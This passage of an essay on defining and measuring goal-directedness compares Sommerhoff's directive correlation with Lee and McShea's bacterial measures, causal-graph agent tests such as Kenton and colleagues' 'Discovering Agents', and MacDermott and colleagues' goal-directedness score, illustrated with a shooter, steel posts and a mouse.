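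Samengo adds that physics never destroys information about the initial state, so information that disappears from what we call the system must end up outside it. After a hit, the angle of the gun still shows how fast the bird was flying. An observer who counts only the result finds that the entropy has fallen, while one who includes the gun finds that it hasn't. She concludes that observers create agents by deciding where to draw the boundary. Sommerhoff also needs a boundary between response and environment, but once someone has drawn it, the observer doesn't decide whether the response matches the environment.

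### Measuring bacteria and a person

Lee and McShea tried to measure goal-directedness in real organisms. They set aside the search for a definition and measured two properties, persistence and plasticity, which they credit to Sommerhoff and Nagel.

*Persistence* is the tendency to move towards the goal more often than chance would explain:

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R).

N is the number of moves, G is the number that go towards the goal (not the focal condition here), and R is the proportion that would do so if the organism moved at random. P is 1 if every move goes towards the goal, and about 0 for random movement. R takes account of the surroundings, since in the corner of a grid, for example, even a random move may have to go towards the goal.

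*Plasticity* is Q = 1/S, where S is the extra distance an organism travels for each extra unit of starting distance from the goal. If the organism always goes straight to the goal, S and Q are both 1. If it travels two extra units for each extra unit of starting distance, S is 2 and Q is 0.5.

Lee and McShea first used recordings of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* in a narrow channel, where a chemical that attracts it became steadily more concentrated towards one end. *E. coli* swims in straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that point it in a random new direction, and its runs are longer when the concentration is rising. They checked each bacterium's position along the channel every half second. The other subject was a person who searched for a hidden source of heat beneath a metal plate by moving one finger along the lines of a grid. The person did this forty times and noticed the heat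 from an average of about four grid units (ten centimetres) away.

| Moves | Towards the goal | Expected by chance | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria, middle of the channel | 13,748 of 26,303 (52.3%) | 50% | 0.05 |
| Person, 3 to 4 units from the heat | 85 of 120 (70.8%) | 44.2% | 0.48 |
| Person, 8 to 9 units from the heat | 19 of 38 (50%) | 45.2% | 0.09 |

The bacteria's persistence was about 0.04 along most of the channel. Their plasticity was much higher, at 0.71 for one finishing line and 0.50 for another nearer the strong end. The person's plasticity was 0.18, but Lee and McShea warn against ranking the person below the bacteria because the two tasks were so different. They conclude that goal-directedness comes in degrees and has at least two partly independent components.

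The plasticity figures may also be biased. Those for bacteria include only the ones that reached the finishing line while the camera was following them. Lee and McShea doubt that this biased the slope, but bacteria that took long detours were less likely to finish in time, especially from far away, so the true plasticity may well be lower. The person's score has the opposite problem, because the researchers measured the starting distance in a straight line but counted the path in steps along the grid. If the heat was three units across and four up, it was five units away, but the shortest path took seven steps, so even a perfect searcher would have scored below 1.

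Using the measures also requires knowing the goal already, and Lee and McShea say that no score shows whether a system is goal-directed. A marble sinking to the bottom of a bowl of honey would score 1 on both measures, because it goes straight there without overshooting. The scores don't measure the match between a response and a circumstance. One would test for that match in the bacteria by comparing the length of their runs with the change in concentration, then reversing the gradient to see whether the longer runs changed direction too.

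### Influence or resemblance

Sommerhoff influenced Lee and McShea. They cite *Analytical Biology* and write that Sommerhoff and Nagel inspired McShea's earlier theory, in which a surrounding field guides a goal-directed organism back on course.

There is no such evidence for Flint, whose essay mentions neither Sommerhoff nor Ashby. He compares his definition with Yudkowsky's, draws on recent work about agents that are part of their own environment, and connects it to the mathematics of dynamical systems. *Measuring Optimization Power* doesn't mention Sommerhoff either, and *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* takes its ideas of robustness and retargetability from Flint. Sommerhoff could have influenced this work indirectly, since Ashby described adaptation as a kind of stability in 1952 and recommended Sommerhoff's book four years later. But anyone who asks how a system can reach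 the same result from different beginnings is likely to arrive at a set of starting states and a set of end states. The resemblance is therefore easy to explain without influence, and Flint's definition lacks the coenetic variable and the matching condition, the parts of Sommerhoff's definition that would be harder to invent independently.

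## Directive correlation as a causal diagram

Sommerhoff's definition is easier to compare with recent work on causation when it is drawn as a diagram. In a *causal graph*, an arrow runs from one variable to another if the first directly affects the second. Sommerhoff's graph has four arrows. Two run from the coenetic variable c, one to the response a and one to the environmental variable e. The other two run from a and e to the focal condition G. No arrow joins a and e because they occur at the same time, so neither can affect the other.

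If c varies at random, the graph implies that the probability of any combination of values is

P(c, a, e, G) = P(c) × P(a | c) × P(e | c) × P(G | a, e),

where P(a | c), for example, is the probability of a response given a value of c.

In the shooting example, long leads go with fast birds because a high speed at t0 causes both. Suppose the shooter's hands shake a little and the birds change speed slightly before the shot. Among birds that all flew at 15 metres per second when the shooter saw them, a lead that is slightly too long is no more likely to meet a fast bird than a slow one, so the correlation between a and e disappears once we hold c fixed. If it didn't, the graph would be missing a common cause, such as a gust that jolts both the gun and the bird, and that cause would belong in c.

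Looking only at successes can have the opposite effect, creating a correlation where there was none. If a shooter picks one of the three leads at random, three of the nine equally likely pairs of lead and speed are hits, and in those three the lead matches the speed perfectly. Someone who examined only the hits would think this shooter highly skilled.

### Setting the lead by chance

An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, replacing whatever normally causes it. In *Final models*, Compagno (2023) illustrates this with ice cream and shark attacks, which increase together because hot weather encourages both, although neither causes the other. Giving away ice cream all winter would not bring more attacks.

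We can do the same to the shooter by drawing each lead from a hat. This removes the arrow from c to a and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. One of the three leads hits at each bird speed, so the hit rate falls from 1 to 1/3. The birds fly as before, which confirms that the lead does not affect their speed.

A fall in the hit rate doesn't always mean that the lead was responding to anything. If nine birds in ten fly at 15 m/s, the gun fixed at 1.5 metres hits 90 per cent of them, and drawing leads from the hat lowers this to 33 per cent too. Shuffling the leads that each shooter actually used is a fairer test. The fixed gun has only one lead, so shuffling doesn't change its hit rate. With the same birds, the adjusting shooter's hit rate falls from 100 per cent to about 81.5 per cent. Shuffling can't detect the gun on a timer, so for that we have to intervene on c instead.

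The two steel posts pass all these tests. Warming the air by 10, 20 or 30 kelvins lengthens both posts by 0.24, 0.48 or 0.72 millimetres, so the beam stays level. If someone heats or cools the left post separately, so that it grows by one of those amounts at random, the beam is level only a third of the time. Renaming the variables turns the model of the posts into the model of the shooter, so no experiment confined to these four variables can tell the two systems apart.

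### Adapting to changed consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a stronger test. It defines an agent as a system that would change its *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow as well as anything could, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm, however, would probably change its prices if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to them.

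Their main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. The ice under it makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time, and there is cheese on the right nine times in ten and otherwise on the left. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

compared with 0.3 if it heads left. If an experimenter puts the cheese mostly on the left, or makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way, heading left becomes the better choice. A mouse that has had time to learn this will switch.

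To represent such changes, Kenton and colleagues give each ordinary variable a *mechanism variable* that determines how the ordinary variable depends on the others. The mouse's policy is one mechanism variable and the slipperiness of the ice is another. An agent's policy depends on the mechanisms that govern the consequences of its actions. The graph therefore has an arrow from a later stage of the process to an earlier one. This does not imply backward causation, because the mouse learns about the ice from previous trials.

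For the shooter, the relevant mechanism is the shot's travel time. If the shot took 0.2 seconds to arrive instead of 0.1, a shooter who learns would double the leads to 2, 3 and 4 metres. If we slipped a half-millimetre plate under the right end of the beam, the left post would have to be half a millimetre longer than the right one to keep the beam level, but it would grow exactly as before. The test therefore excludes the posts. It also distinguishes the shooter from the bird, which would not halve its speed to suit the slower shot.

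Learning a new lead is already a medium-term directive correlation in Sommerhoff's scheme, but Kenton and colleagues add a further condition. The policy must stop responding to the changed mechanism if the action no longer has any effects. Suppose slower cartridges are also heavier, and their weight carries the barrel further ahead as the shooter swings it. If the extra distance happened to be right for every weight of cartridge, the shooter's rule would be directively correlated with the flight time, but only by luck, as with the posts. If bulletproof glass were then placed in front of the birds, the heavy cartridges would still carry the barrel forward, but a shooter who lengthened the lead in order to hit birds, and who knew about the glass, would have no reason to continue.

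If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to the ice, so its position was only a means. A similar experiment can help determine whether the shooter's goal is a hit or dinner. Suppose the dog starts eating every bird it fetches. The shooter's goal is a hit if he still learns how far ahead of the bird to aim with new cartridges, and it was dinner if he no longer bothers to learn this.

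Despite these gains, Kenton and colleagues' test is less suited to Sommerhoff's project because it excludes some systems that meet his definition. If someone converts a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat will not adapt, so they conclude that it isn't an agent. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. They reach the same conclusion about AI systems that stop learning after training. A gun that computes its lead by a fixed rule meets Sommerhoff's definition but would also fail the test.

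### Goals that leave a pattern in the data

Compagno looks for goals in records of what people do, without requiring an experiment on them. Suppose that good weather and heating each add one step of warmth to a room, so that the room is cold with neither, warm with one, and hot with both. The electricity bill is high whenever the heating is on. All four combinations of weather and heating are physically possible, and knowing the weather doesn't help us predict whether the heating is on.

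If someone wants the room to be warm, two of the combinations no longer occur. The heating is on when the weather is bad and off when it is good, so heating and weather are now dependent, although no law of physics links them. Compagno treats a goal as a constraint on which combinations occur, in addition to the causal laws. The table gives four possible goals and adds the matching condition for each in Sommerhoff's terms, where a is 1 if the heating is on and e is 1 if the weather is good.

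| Goal | Combinations that fit it | Matching condition | One setting for all weather? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm room | Bad weather with heating on; good weather with heating off | a + e − 1 = 0 | No |
| Never hot | All except good weather with heating on | a × e = 0 | Yes, off |
| Never cold | All except bad weather with heating off | (1 − a)(1 − e) = 0 | Yes, on |
| Low bill | Heating off in any weather | a = 0 | Yes, off |

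Only the first goal, a warm room, requires directive correlation, because it is the only one that requires a different response to each kind of weather. Compagno holds that all three temperature goals make the heating depend on the weather, which is true if all the combinations that fit the goal actually occur. But someone who only wants to avoid a hot room can leave the heating off all year, and their record will be identical to that of someone who wants a low bill.

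Compagno also considers a model without goals, in which the weather affects the room's temperature, the temperature leads someone to form an intention, and the intention leads them to switch on the heating. The heating and the weather then determine the later temperature. This is Sommerhoff's graph with a couple of extra steps between c and a. Compagno objects that warmth and the heating bill are both just effects of the heating in such a graph, so nothing in it shows that the heating is on for the sake of warmth. In his own models, he therefore reverses the arrow from the heating to its intended effect.

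Directive correlation provides a partial answer. It distinguishes a warm room from a low bill, even in a purely causal graph, because only the warm room requires the heating to match the weather. It doesn't distinguish the warm room from further effects of the warmth, such as a contented cat, because they require the same match.

His method also cannot exclude the posts, because the analyst has to decide in advance which variable is an action. Compagno calls this choice arbitrary. If we called the left post's growth an action, its match with the right post's growth would count as evidence that the left post was trying to keep the beam level.

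### Predicting a decision from a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us to predict its behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this into a number. They start with a *utility function*, which assigns a value to each outcome, such as 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. For every level of success that a policy could achieve, they find the policy that achieves it while otherwise being as random as possible. They then take whichever of these policies best predicts what the system does and compare it with a random guess. For a single decision with n options,

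score = average of ln p − ln(1/n),

where p is the probability that the best policy gave to the option the system actually chose.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction also gives that direction a probability of 0.8. The average of ln p is −0.50, and ln(1/2) is −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, and so would one that always ran away, because its behaviour would be equally predictable. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that one could give the second mouse a negative score.

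The measure gives the following scores for the shooting example, with three possible leads and a utility of 1 for a hit. The last row uses three possible lengths for the left post and a utility of 1 for a level beam.

| System | Success rate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Shooter who always adjusts correctly | 100% | 1.10 |
| Shooter who adjusts correctly 80% of the time | 80% | 0.46 |
| Random leads | 33% | 0 |
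| Fixed gun, all three speeds equally common | 33% | 0 |
| Fixed gun, nine birds in ten at 15 m/s | 90% | 0.70 |
| Left steel post | 100% | 1.10 |

The fixed gun does not respond to the birds, but when most of them fly at the right speed it scores higher than a shooter who adjusts correctly four times in five. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on the situations a system happens to be in, and suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might help. Making all three speeds equally common reduces the gun's score to zero, but would not affect the post, which does as well as a perfect shooter.

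The measure handles degrees of skill better than directive correlation, which can describe them only by allowing for error. In one experiment, a simulated agent had to cross a grid while avoiding a cliff. MacDermott and colleagues scored the best possible policy as they enlarged the target. The score fell from 37.8 with a target of one square to 16.8 with three, and was 18.9 with four. Reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of a goal because more policies would do so by accident.

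The measure does not help us decide whether the goal is a hit or dinner. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects a later outcome only through an earlier one, the earlier outcome scores at least as high. Being on course to hit therefore scores at least as high as a hit, which scores at least as high as dinner. At the extreme, any policy without randomness can get the highest possible score with respect to its own actions, as the fixed gun does for leading every bird by 1.5 metres.

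### The choice of variables

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that such a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. Each possibility requires a different utility function, and they doubt that anyone could define goals precisely enough outside toy examples. They also imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Random behaviour then achieves the outcome as reliably as any other, and they think that whether the mouse counts as pursuing the black hole depends on how one sets up the model. Sommerhoff's definition handles this case well, since there is no directive correlation when the outcome doesn't require the mouse's movements to match anything.

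Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) make a more general version of this point in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They argue that to call something an agent, we have to decide where its boundary lies, which causal variables to use, what counts as a meaningful goal and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. Even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could be said to have the goal of setting it to 20. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to future work, but Kenton and colleagues had already conceded the point about variables. If a model leaves out the variable an agent really values, Kenton's procedure will label one of that variable's causes as the goal. A shooter who wanted only dinner would seem to want hits if the graph left out dinner. The number of agents can also depend on the graph's level of detail. In one AI example, a component that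 chooses actions and another that predicts their rewards appear as two agents in a detailed graph and as one in a coarser graph.

The same objection applies to Sommerhoff's choice of variables. Suppose we record the *aiming error* (the difference between the actual lead and the lead that would hit) instead of the lead in metres. A perfect shooter's aiming error is zero at every speed. The response therefore no longer varies with c, and the directive correlation disappears, although the shooter has done nothing differently.

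He could reply that the aiming error is not a legitimate response variable, because it describes the bird as well as the shooter. But changing the system's boundary can have the same effect. Some gunsights calculate the lead and shift the aiming mark, so that the shooter only has to keep the mark on the target. The shooter and the sight together adjust the lead to the bird's speed, but the shooter alone does the same thing every time. These are two different systems, so we can say without contradiction that only one shows directive correlation.

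Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to choose variables that they know how to measure and set, and that are logically independent, so that no value of one rules out a value of another. Logical independence is very close to orthogonality, and it excludes the two pans of a balance for the same reason.

The rules allow more than one acceptable set of variables. Whether a directive correlation holds is still an objective matter once someone has stated the variables, the range and the focal condition. Saying only that the gun is goal-directed leaves those choices out. If we took that to mean that some acceptable choice of variables gives a directive correlation, it would be a fact independent of any observer, but the left steel post would be goal-directed too.
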